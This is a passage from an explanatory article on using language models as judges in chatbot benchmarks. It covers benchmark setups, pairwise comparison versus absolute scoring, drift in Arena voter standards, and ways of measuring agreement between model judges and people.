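| Test | Prompts | Baseline | Judge | What the judge returns |
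|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80, with two turns each | None for scoring | GPT-4 | A grade from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | One letter, weighted by its probability |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 (2024) | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | One of five verdicts |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (2025) | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative ones | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | One of five verdicts |

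A strong baseline can make weak models hard to rank. Lushtaku and colleagues tested eight small open-weight models (ones anyone can download), with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge. On Arena-Hard v2.0, the five weakest had win rates between 0% and 4%, too close to zero to show much about their order. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4's old answers as the baseline, the same five ranged from 3% to 37%. The strongest of the eight, Qwen3.5-9B, had win rates of 85% on MT-Bench and 50% on Arena-Hard v2.0.

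MT-Bench can still tell weak models apart, but a nine-billion-parameter model now easily beats GPT-4's 2023 answers. Even among small models, the benchmark isn't always precise. When Lushtaku and colleagues ran successive sizes of Qwen3.5, MT-Bench separated them less cleanly than AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard did.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested each of 22 models as the baseline for Arena-Hard v2.0, with five judges, and argues for choosing a model of middling performance.

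### How much the instructions matter

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested Arena-Hard's instructions on 500 prompts with GPT-4.1 as the judge, keeping the answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline o3-mini fixed. With the standard instructions, the judge rated 18.5% of the prompts as ties. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, ties rose to 43.5%, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 53.5 to 49.4 out of 100.

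The shorter prompt also dropped the instructions to write an answer first and to look for errors, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only cause. In another version, Yorke told the judge to put accuracy ahead of helpfulness. The score moved by only half a point, and the judge changed its verdict on a few more prompts than when Yorke reran the standard instructions.

Yorke's findings mean that a score depends partly on the prompt, so developers who change the prompt can't safely compare their results with anyone else's. The findings don't show which instructions give better verdicts, because Yorke had no correct verdicts to check them against.

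### What developers use in 2026

Arena-Hard v2.0 appears to be the most common of these tests in recent reports on open-weight models. The gap between two models on it can depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives separate scores for the test's two halves, hard prompts and creative writing. Nemotron 3 Nano and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored almost the same on the hard prompts (72.1 and 71.2), but far apart on creative writing (63.2 and 25.9).

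The judge is often GPT-4.1, as in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) and *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (July 2026), which introduced the audio and text model Audex. Both reports leave out style control so that their numbers are comparable with those other developers have published. Developers have in effect settled on their own convention, since Arena-Hard's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official setup and GPT-4.1 as the alternative.

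Not everyone follows it. For example, *SPARD* (2026), a paper on training methods, used GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the baseline for the creative-writing prompts. Scores reported as "Arena-Hard v2.0" could therefore be different measurements.

AlpacaEval is now used mainly in research on training methods, such as *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI also kept it for *Olmo 3* (2025), but replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 as the judge to make the test more reliable and cut its cost by about 90%. MT-Bench is still available in toolkits like JudgeArena, but developers rarely seem to present it as a main result.

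Some developers have moved away from this kind of test. For conversation and instruction-following, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists IFBench, whose instructions a program can verify, and Multi-Challenge, which tests longer conversations, but not Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's age may be one reason. Li and colleagues promised frequent updates, but the dataset page for LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* shows none since May 2025. These examples all come from open-weight models and academic work, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic run in-house.

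A test can be repeated only while its judge model is available. After that, nobody can add a new model to the old table on equal terms. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an openly documented model of the same name, left Arena-Hard out of its main results because the judge model was unavailable for those runs. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which was the judge for the multilingual version of Arena-Hard.

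An open-weight judge avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy. It can also be cheap. Lushtaku and colleagues paid about 25 cents per thousand judgments for Gemma 4 31B, less than for any of the closed models they tried.

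## Asking for a comparison or for a score

GPT-4 gives each MT-Bench answer a grade, while Arena's visitors only choose between two answers. Many researchers consider comparisons more dependable. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), for example, describe them in *Who can we trust?* as more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgment. The evidence supports this for human judges. It is mixed for model judges, because seeing two answers side by side makes a judge more sensitive to every difference between them, including differences that shouldn't count.

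### Why comparing can be easier than scoring

The case for comparisons goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), in which the American psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. He assumed that each sample makes an impression on the observer that varies from one occasion to the next. Observers report only which of two samples seems better, without giving either a number, and the share of verdicts each sample wins shows how far apart they are. Arena's Bradley–Terry scores work on the same principle, with a slightly different curve linking the gap in quality to the share of wins.

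A comparison also cancels out differences in how strict the judges are. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is its quality, q, plus the judge's leniency, d. If one judge scores answer A and another scores answer B, the scores differ by

(q_A + d₁) − (q_B + d₂) = (q_A − q_B) + (d₁ − d₂)

A lenient judge can therefore give the worse answer the higher score. If one judge looks at both answers together, d₁ and d₂ are the same and cancel out, which leaves only the difference in quality. Judges don't need to share a scale or remember the standard they used last month. This is why Arena asks its visitors for comparisons. Chiang and colleagues also wanted voting to take little effort, and visitors only have to click on the better answer.

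Thurstone later wrote, in *The Measurement of Value*, that his unit of measurement was "frankly subjective" but allowed formal checks of internal consistency. For example, if people prefer A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C, and new votes between A and C can show that they don't. Grades can't fail this test, because if A's grade is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

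The argument is weaker for a model judge that grades everything itself. If GPT-4 is too generous, it is probably too generous to every model, so the ranking stays the same. Leniency matters again when a developer switches judges. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than comparisons in that case.

### Rising standards on Arena

Arena's votes offer a good test of the argument for human judges, because voters can give a relative verdict (this answer is better) or an absolute one ("both are bad"). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, November 2026) measured how each kind of verdict changed over time. The study started from the common complaint that a chatbot has got worse since launch. Sometimes the company has changed the model, but users may also have come to expect more.

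To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues kept only votes between "frozen" models. These are dated versions that companies present as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, and models with fixed open weights, such as Llama-2-70b-chat. That left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024. They then fitted this equation to the votes:

chance of "both are bad" = α + β × months since May 2023

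Each pair of models has its own α, so a pair of weak models can start with a higher share of "both are bad" votes than a pair of strong ones. β therefore measures only how verdicts on the same two models changed. The estimate of β is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

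Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. These are the results for January to August 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes:

| Verdict | Average | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.2% of votes | +1.91 |
| Tie | 19.3% of votes | +0.05 |
| One answer wins | 63.5% of votes | −1.96 |
| The stronger model wins | 66.5% of decisive votes | 0.00 |

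A decisive vote is one that picks a winner. The last row covers pairs whose ratings differ by at least 20 points, and its trend has a standard error of 0.13. The study could have missed a change of about two percentage points in either direction in the stronger model's share over the whole period. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points in the same months.

In 2023, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and levelled off around December. Most of the evidence that relative verdicts hold steady therefore comes from 2024.

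### Other explanations for the harsher verdicts

People may have started asking harder questions. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for each prompt's language, whether it involved code or maths, and seven measures of difficulty, the rise shrank only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy, single-turn English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points a month. The vote records don't include the prompts, so the questions may have become harder in ways that these adjustments miss.

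A company can also run an unchanged model differently, for instance with a new limit on answer length. Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was 1.16 points a month. Arena's programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the study, and allowing for a separate jump at each change reduced the rise to 1.03 points. Changes like these may explain part of the trend, but it stayed positive in all 28 versions of the analysis, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

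The remaining possibility was that pickier people had joined the site. The records identify voters by a scrambled network address, so Chen and colleagues could follow 24,508 addresses whose votes spanned at least a month. Verdicts from the same address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. When the same address judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes. A household or an office can share an address, so following addresses isn't quite the same as following individuals.

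Newcomers became harsher too. With each passing month, a newcomer's first vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad", presumably because newcomers had got used to better AI before visiting Arena. Standards seem to change slowly, since voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote. The data can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws.

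Across the site as a whole, models seem to have improved, but voters rejected both answers about as often as before. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have scored 78% against one from May 2023. Yet 20.6% of all votes in August 2024 were "both are bad", compared with 19.4% at the start.

### Correcting for the drift

Of the 18 frozen models with enough votes to study separately, 17 seemed to be getting worse. The average rise in "both are bad" votes was 1.40 points a month. For each model, Chen and colleagues used pairs that didn't include it to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

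Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes for one model rises from 15% to 22% in six months, while the share for the reference pairs rises by six points. Only one point of the model's seven-point rise then needs a separate explanation. The same correction could work for a model judge's grades. A developer who changes the judge can have the new one regrade a fixed set of old answers to see how much the grades change.

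Rising standards can also affect Arena-style scores slightly, even when preferences don't change. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model. If the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and 70% of all votes are decisive, it leads by about 83 points. If voters become pickier and only 56% of votes are decisive, the lead shrinks to about 66 points, though the two models stay in the same order.

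All of these verdicts came from people, so the study doesn't show whether people or models judge better. It is evidence that people's comparisons change less over time than their absolute verdicts. A model judge also has no obvious reason to become pickier unless someone replaces it with a new version.

### What happens when a model judges both ways

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 both compare and score the same MT-Bench answers, then treated the answer with the higher score as the winner. On first-turn questions, both methods picked a winner in only 662 of 1,138 comparisons, and they agreed in 97% of those. With ties included, agreement was 70%.

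These figures imply that GPT-4's scores and comparisons picked opposite winners only about 20 times. In roughly 320 other cases, one method found a winner and the other a tie. The main difference was that scores produced more ties, which also lowered their agreement with human votes. With ties included, GPT-4's comparisons matched human votes 66% of the time and its scores 60%, but without ties both matched 85% of the time.

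In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested whether such ties hide real differences. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers to Arena prompts. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared the two answers in each pair directly, only 3.9% of the pairs tied.

Most of the extra verdicts agreed with the reference scores that came with the data. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared those answers directly, it picked the one with the higher reference score about 78% of the time. Landesberg also measured "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves. If random choice gives an average quality of 0.70 and perfect choice gives 0.80, a judge that reaches 0.75 has a recovery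 of 50%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.1% with scores and 61.2% with comparisons.

Comparison lost its advantage in a smaller test with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% when it scored all four answers and 68.6% when it compared all six possible pairs, which took about twice as many tokens. GPT-4.1 mini also did better with scores, with 26.2% from scoring and 12.3% from comparing pairs.

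The GPT-5 test had only 40 prompts, though, and recovery with GPT-5's scores had been just 21% on the same kind of task with 5,000 prompts. The reference scores are also only a proxy for quality. Landesberg concluded that the benefit of comparing depends on the judge and the task, which seems right.

Ties matter most when someone has to choose one answer to one prompt. Over hundreds of prompts, a judge can miss many small differences and still put the models in the right order.

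Seeing a second answer can help a judge even when the aim is to grade each one. *MENLO* (2025) tested how well model judges assess whether answers in 47 languages read like a native speaker's. The judges graded answers either alone or in pairs, with a detailed grading guide in both cases. Seeing pairs improved their accuracy at picking the preferred answer by up to 18 points and raised macro-F1, a measure of how accurate the grades themselves are, by up to 12.4 points.

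### When comparing amplifies a bias

The same sensitivity becomes a weakness when the worse answer looks better. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both formats on ordinary MT-Bench answers and on 319 pairs from LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool judges. In each LLMBar pair, one answer follows the instruction, and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. This is how often each judge's verdict matched the human one:

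| Judge | Ordinary answers, comparing | Ordinary answers, scoring | Deceptive answers, comparing | Deceptive answers, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 52% | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 62% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 55% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 52% | 86% | 88% |

Language-model judges were more accurate on ordinary answers when they compared two answers than when they scored each one, but less accurate on deceptive answers. When comparing, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the deceptive answer so often that it did worse than chance. For GPT-4o, then the strongest judge, the two methods differed by only two points on deceptive answers, so this problem may be small for current models.

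Ties explain some of the pattern. On ordinary answers, the judges gave whole-number scores, and a tied score counted as a mistake if the person had picked a winner. On deceptive answers, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. A judge that gives a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5 then gives a score of 4.4, so exact ties are rare. The ordinary answers were therefore a harder test of scoring than the deceptive ones.

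Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations for 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it. They liken this to an interviewer hiring an engineer who is swayed by how fluently the candidates speak. Some of the human labels are debatable, however. In the example they print, the task is to write a witty headline summarising a study that links spinach to intelligence. The label favours "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?", but many editors would agree with the judge, which chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!"

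Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, avoided this difficulty by using instructions that a program can check. One prompt requires exactly three paragraphs explaining how to pay taxes, with certain keywords and a bulleted list. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite answers that followed every formatting instruction, making them more assertive, wordier or more flattering while still following the instructions. Four open-weight judges then assessed only the formatting, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

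When the judges scored the answers separately, 85% to 93% of the pairs tied. When they compared the answers directly, only 2% to 7% tied, even though the prompt allowed ties and told them to ignore length. In another test, where one answer in each pair broke an instruction but sounded assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate.

They then repeated the experiment on MT-Bench, rewriting whichever answer the judge had rejected. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing but only 9% when scoring. This result is harder to interpret because no program can check these answers. A more confident or detailed version may sometimes be better, although the rewriting instructions ruled out any change to the facts.

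Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a similar gap between verdicts and scores. Two small OpenAI models judged answers to 29 tasks, making 50 comparisons for each task and scoring each answer 50 times. They usually picked a winner, although the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other. These small differences don't prove the answers were equally good, because the average score was above nine, which left little room for a better answer to score higher.

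### Is scoring less biased, or just less precise?

A judge that gives nearly everything a nine will seem unaffected by superficial changes, but it will also miss real improvements. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, shows that whole-number scores can be too coarse to reveal a judge's preference. One judge, UniSRM, gave the same score to recordings with and without added silence about 85% of the time, but in direct comparisons it chose the version with added silence only 7% of the time.

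Scoring can also be heavily biased. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with stories by models without that training. The researchers had their model judges score each story separately on five qualities, such as empathy and authenticity, partly because comparison can amplify biases. The reasoning model's story still got the higher average score in 59 of 60 pairs, while seven human readers gave the reasoning models only 55% of their votes.

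The readers often disagreed with one another, so a close result among them is unsurprising. But in the 20 pairs written by two DeepSeek models, the readers slightly preferred the model without reasoning training, while the judges chose the model with it in 19 pairs, although the researchers had tuned these judges to match human ratings of earlier stories.

Comparing two answers detects small differences in quality better than scoring each one separately, but it also gives tone and polish more influence. Scoring reduces that influence mostly when the judge has a clear criterion, such as the formatting rules in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, rather than one that leaves much more room for interpretation, such as "empathy".

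### What comparisons cost

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. For n models it is

n(n − 1) / 2

Comparing every pair of models takes 45 comparisons per prompt for 10 models and 1,225 for 50, about 27 times as many. On a test with 500 prompts, comparing every pair of 50 models takes 612,500 judgments, while scoring each answer once takes 25,000.

A model judge could make all 612,500 comparisons for about $150 at the rate Lushtaku and colleagues paid, 25 cents per thousand judgments, or for about $300 if it saw each pair in both orders. With human voters, the number of comparisons is a serious obstacle, since Arena's text leaderboard would take about seven weeks to collect that many votes at its November 2026 rate.

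Models can be ranked without comparing every pair. Arena samples some of the pairs, and Arena-Hard compares each model with a single baseline, so the number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of models. Its ranking depends on the baseline, and *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* concludes that choosing the baseline well matters as much as choosing the judge. Both methods also assume that preferences are transitive, but Qian and colleagues found that model judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

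A more basic limitation is that comparisons only rank models against one another. A score of 1,500 on Arena indicates how a model is likely to do against its rivals, but not whether its answers are good enough for a particular use. The top-ranked model might still be too unreliable for medical advice.

A comparison can also produce a winner when both answers are bad. In the MT-Bench question about Benjamin's books, both assistants got the total wrong. A judge that prefers one of them because its total is closer or its explanation is clearer gives that model a win for a wrong answer. Arena's "both are bad" button lets voters reject both answers, but if the ranking treats those votes as ties, two bad answers count the same as two equally good ones.

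### When to use a score or a checklist

A score is better than a comparison when the question is whether an answer meets a standard. A company deciding whether to release a customer-service chatbot needs to know how often it gives the wrong refund policy. The chatbot could beat last year's version in 70% of comparisons and still make that mistake too often to be released.

Checklists work well when someone can say in advance what a good answer must contain. In the tax example, a judge or a program can check the number of paragraphs, the keywords and the bulleted list separately and add up the results, so tone has little chance to influence the total. Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scoring for this kind of task and for judging correctness. They also advise against forced choices when the answers are likely to be about equally good.

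Scoring also suits schoolwork, because each student needs a mark. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), model judges mark one student's maths solution at a time, using a reference answer and a rubric (a written marking scheme) that gives partial credit. Even with this help, the study found that leading models struggled to mark real students' reasoning. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. It kept the rubric fixed, varied the judge, and concluded that a clear rubric matters more than a very capable judge. The two findings may be compatible, since following an unusual proof takes more skill than checking whether an essay mentions a required point.

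Comparisons are more useful than scores when both models give acceptable answers, or when many people with different standards do the judging. They also suit questions of taste, such as which of two travel posts is more engaging.

A judge can also combine the formats. In PREPAIR, a method from Jeong and colleagues, the judge analyses each answer separately and then compares the answers with those analyses in view. For GPT-4o mini, this raised accuracy on deceptive answers from 68% to 78% but lowered it on ordinary answers from 67% to 64%. For GPT-4o, it made almost no difference to either. The method needs an extra call to the judge for each answer, though developers can reuse the analysis whenever that answer appears in another comparison.

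Chen and colleagues suggest asking human voters separately, in every battle, which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable. A vote on two poor answers could then still help rank the models while recording that the voter found neither acceptable.

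## Measuring how often model judges agree with people

Researchers usually check a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. That result depends heavily on how researchers count ties, and it doesn't mean that GPT-4 judged answers better than people did.

### How to calculate agreement

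If each judge can answer A, B or tie, then

agreement with ties = comparisons with the same verdict / all comparisons

Two judges who chose among the three verdicts at random would agree a third of the time. The rate without ties leaves out every comparison in which either judge called a tie:

agreement without ties = comparisons with the same winner / comparisons in which both picked a winner

Here, random choice gives 50%.

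Zheng and colleagues reported both rates. When several people had voted on the same pair of answers, the researchers used the probability that GPT-4 would agree with a randomly chosen voter. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted the result as a tie if its verdict changed with the order.

Two judges can also agree often just because both usually favour the same model. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

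κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the agreement rate expected if each judge kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose two judges agree on 85% of comparisons. If each picks model X half the time, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.70. If each picks model X 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), so κ falls to 0.17.

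In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), model judges compared research plans. GPT-5 Thinking matched the majority of human experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their κ values were 0.44 and 0.27. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini. The sample was small and each κ had a margin of error of about 0.2, so the difference between the two judges may be sampling error.

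Krippendorff's alpha (α) works on the same scale as κ and can handle more than two judges at once.

### GPT-4 and people in 2023

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with the roughly 3,000 MT-Bench votes from their 58 recruits, and with another 3,000 votes from Arena. These are the agreement rates when GPT-4 compared answers directly:

| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench first turn | 66% | 85% |
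| Two people, MT-Bench first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a visitor, Arena | 64% | 87% |

People usually quote the figures that exclude ties, in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, GPT-4's lead on the first turn is three points, and on the second turn people agreed with one another slightly more than with GPT-4. Even the four-point lead is uncertain, because it is based on 859 comparisons for GPT-4 and 479 for pairs of people, which gives a margin of error of about four points. The true margin is larger because the same voters and questions appear many times.

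The voting page showed people GPT-4's explanation when their vote differed from its verdict, which could have raised agreement. They called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. A fair agreement rate has to use the votes people cast before seeing the explanation, since otherwise it partly measures how persuasive GPT-4 is.

### What dropping the ties removes

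On the first turn, leaving out ties reduced the GPT-4–human comparisons from 1,343 to 859, a loss of 36%. The published rates are enough to work out roughly what happened in all 1,343:

| What GPT-4 and the person did | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the same winner | about 730 | 54% |
| Picked opposite winners | about 130 | 10% |
| Both called a tie | about 155 | 12% |
| One picked a winner, the other called a tie | about 330 | 24% |

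More than two thirds of the disagreements were therefore between a tie and a winner. GPT-4 reversed a person's choice in only about one comparison in ten, which is a good result. But the "85% agreement" figure covers only the comparisons in which both picked a winner, which readers could easily miss. Across all the comparisons, GPT-4 and the person picked the same winner just over half the time.

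The missing comparisons are also harder than average. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) measured tie rates for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% across pairs of nearly equal models.

Leaving out ties can make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one, because a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on difficult pairs is then scored on the easier ones. On Arena's votes, Claude-v1 agreed with people 84% of the time and GPT-4 87% when ties were excluded, but the rates fell to 53% and 64% when ties were included. Claude-v1 often changed its verdict when the answers switched places, and those cases were counted as ties. Removing ties left 48% of Claude-v1's comparisons and 63% of GPT-4's.

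Including ties in the agreement rate also causes a problem, because the rate then depends on how often people and the model judge call a tie. Zheng and colleagues asked their human voters to use the tie button sparingly but did not give GPT-4 that instruction.

In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 battles from Search Arena, a version of Arena for models that search the web. Users had called 20.5% of the battles a tie and another 11.4% "both bad", while GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25%. With so few ties, GPT-4.1 could have matched at most about 72% of the users' verdicts, even if it had agreed with users on every battle where they picked a winner.

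GPT-4.1 agreed with users in 1,137 of the 1,714 battles where they preferred the first model and in 1,161 of the 1,761 where they preferred the second. It picked the opposite winner in 1,102 battles. Agreement was about 68% excluding ties and 48% including them.

The instructions probably explain some of the missing ties. GPT-4.1 was told to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and offered nearly identical information, whereas users press "tie" for a much wider range of reasons. GPT-4.1 also had no separate option for marking both answers as bad.

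Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with a simpler method, which lists the facts a good answer should contain and counts how many each answer includes. Counting facts produced more ties, so it picked the users' winner less often than GPT-4.1 (1,862 times versus 2,298) but also picked the opposite winner less often (817 versus 1,102). Excluding ties, it agreed with users about 70% of the time, slightly more than GPT-4.1 did.

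### Close models are harder to judge

Zheng and colleagues also calculated agreement separately for each pair of models, excluding ties. Agreement was about 70% for models with similar win rates and nearly 100% for those with the most different win rates.

The overall rate therefore depends on which models are in the test. If half the comparisons are between close models, with 70% agreement, and half are between very unequal ones, with 98%, the overall rate is 84%. Removing the weakest models would lower it, even with the same judge. MT-Bench's six models included LLaMA-13B, which won only about 2% to 15% of its comparisons in each category. Developers in 2026 mostly want to compare much more closely matched models, so the 70% is more relevant to them than the 85%.

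A similar pattern appears in other tasks. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, and uses a model judge to score each result. When the scores of two results differed by less than two points, people preferred the higher-scoring one 46.7% of the time, which is close to chance. When the scores differed by more than ten points, people preferred the higher-scoring one 87% of the time.

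How often a model judge agrees with people also depends on how much the people agree with one another. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each chat reply. On a two-way label, the model judge scored 0.755 on replies where only two of the five people agreed, 0.80 where three or four did, and 0.93 where all five did. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies.

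### The highest agreement a judge could reach

Zheng and colleagues pointed out why a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with one another. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the agreement rate between people is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its rate is two thirds. The judge can get this higher rate by siding with the majority, even if it evaluates the answers no better than people do.

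The same reasoning gives a ceiling for the MT-Bench result. Let q be the probability that a person votes the way most people would. Assume that q is the same for every person and every pair of answers, and that people depart from the majority independently of one another. Two people agree if both vote with the majority or both vote against it, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.81, which gives q ≈ 0.89

A judge that always predicted the majority correctly would then agree with any one person 89% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, which is between this maximum and the 81% rate at which two people agreed with each other.

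Under these assumptions, GPT-4 agreed with the majority in about 94% of comparisons. It would therefore predict popular opinion better than one typical voter, who would match the majority 89% of the time, but worse than a vote among three people, which would match it about 97% of the time. So 85% is not evidence of superhuman judging. A superhuman judge would notice things that voters miss, such as the backwards claim about interest rates in Vicuna-13B's answer about the Federal Reserve, and its agreement with the voters would fall each time it did.

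Assuming a constant q is unrealistic because some pairs of answers are much harder to judge than others. If everyone agrees on half the comparisons and all the disagreements come from the other half, the ceiling is about 87%. In the extreme case, where people agree completely on some comparisons and choose at random on the rest, the ceiling drops to 81%, the same as the rate at which two people agree.

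Zheng and colleagues also measured how often a person agreed with the majority of people who had voted on the same answers. People agreed with the majority 90% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) mistakenly cites the 2023 study as evidence that GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more than individual people did.

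But the 90% isn't a fair score for people either, because each person's own vote helped to form the majority. When two people vote on a pair, they agree 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues counted a split vote as half a match for each person, which gives 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5, or 90.5%. The 90% therefore follows from the 81% and isn't further evidence of how well one person can predict the others.

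### Checking Arena's votes against experts

Agreement with voters is only useful if the votes are reliable. Chiang and colleagues tested the votes by having experts rejudge 160 Arena battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. GPT-4 judged the same battles.

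| Agreement between | Battles with Llama-2-13B | Battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors and each expert | 73%, 78% | 74%, 83% |
| The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and each expert | 81%, 79% | 76%, 79% |
| Arena visitors and GPT-4 | 76% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a right answer, where a reasonable person could prefer either response. They thought visitors agreed with experts less often mainly because visitors made mistakes and missed factual errors. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more than visitors did in three of the four cases, though most of the differences are small for a sample of 160 battles.

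They concluded that the votes were of decent quality, but these rates are less reassuring than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. It won 81% of those against Llama-2-13B according to visitors, and 89% and 87% according to the experts. Someone who always voted for GPT-4 Turbo without reading anything would have agreed with the experts about 88% of the time, more than the visitors did. If none of the votes were ties, chance agreement between the visitors and the first expert would be

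0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.75

The observed rate was 73%, so κ is slightly below zero. κ between the two experts on the same battles is about 0.5. The visitors did better in the other three comparisons, with κ between about 0.2 and 0.4, but this is still weak evidence that a single Arena vote matches a careful fact-checker's judgment.

The evidence is better for the ranking. Visitors and experts all put GPT-4 Turbo far ahead of Llama-2-13B, though the visitors understated the gap. Their win rate amounts to a lead of about 250 points on Arena's scale, compared with between 330 and 370 for the experts.

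Experts and ordinary users can also want different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random, and the experts' scores predicted those ratings no better than the judge's did. A judge's agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose ratings it was compared with.

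### Newer judges on old and new answers

Judges have improved enormously since 2023, but their agreement with MT-Bench's voters has hardly moved. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on those votes and on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. These are some of their results:

| Judge | Agreement with MT-Bench voters | κ with MT-Bench voters | Picks the correct answer on JudgeBench |
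|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% |
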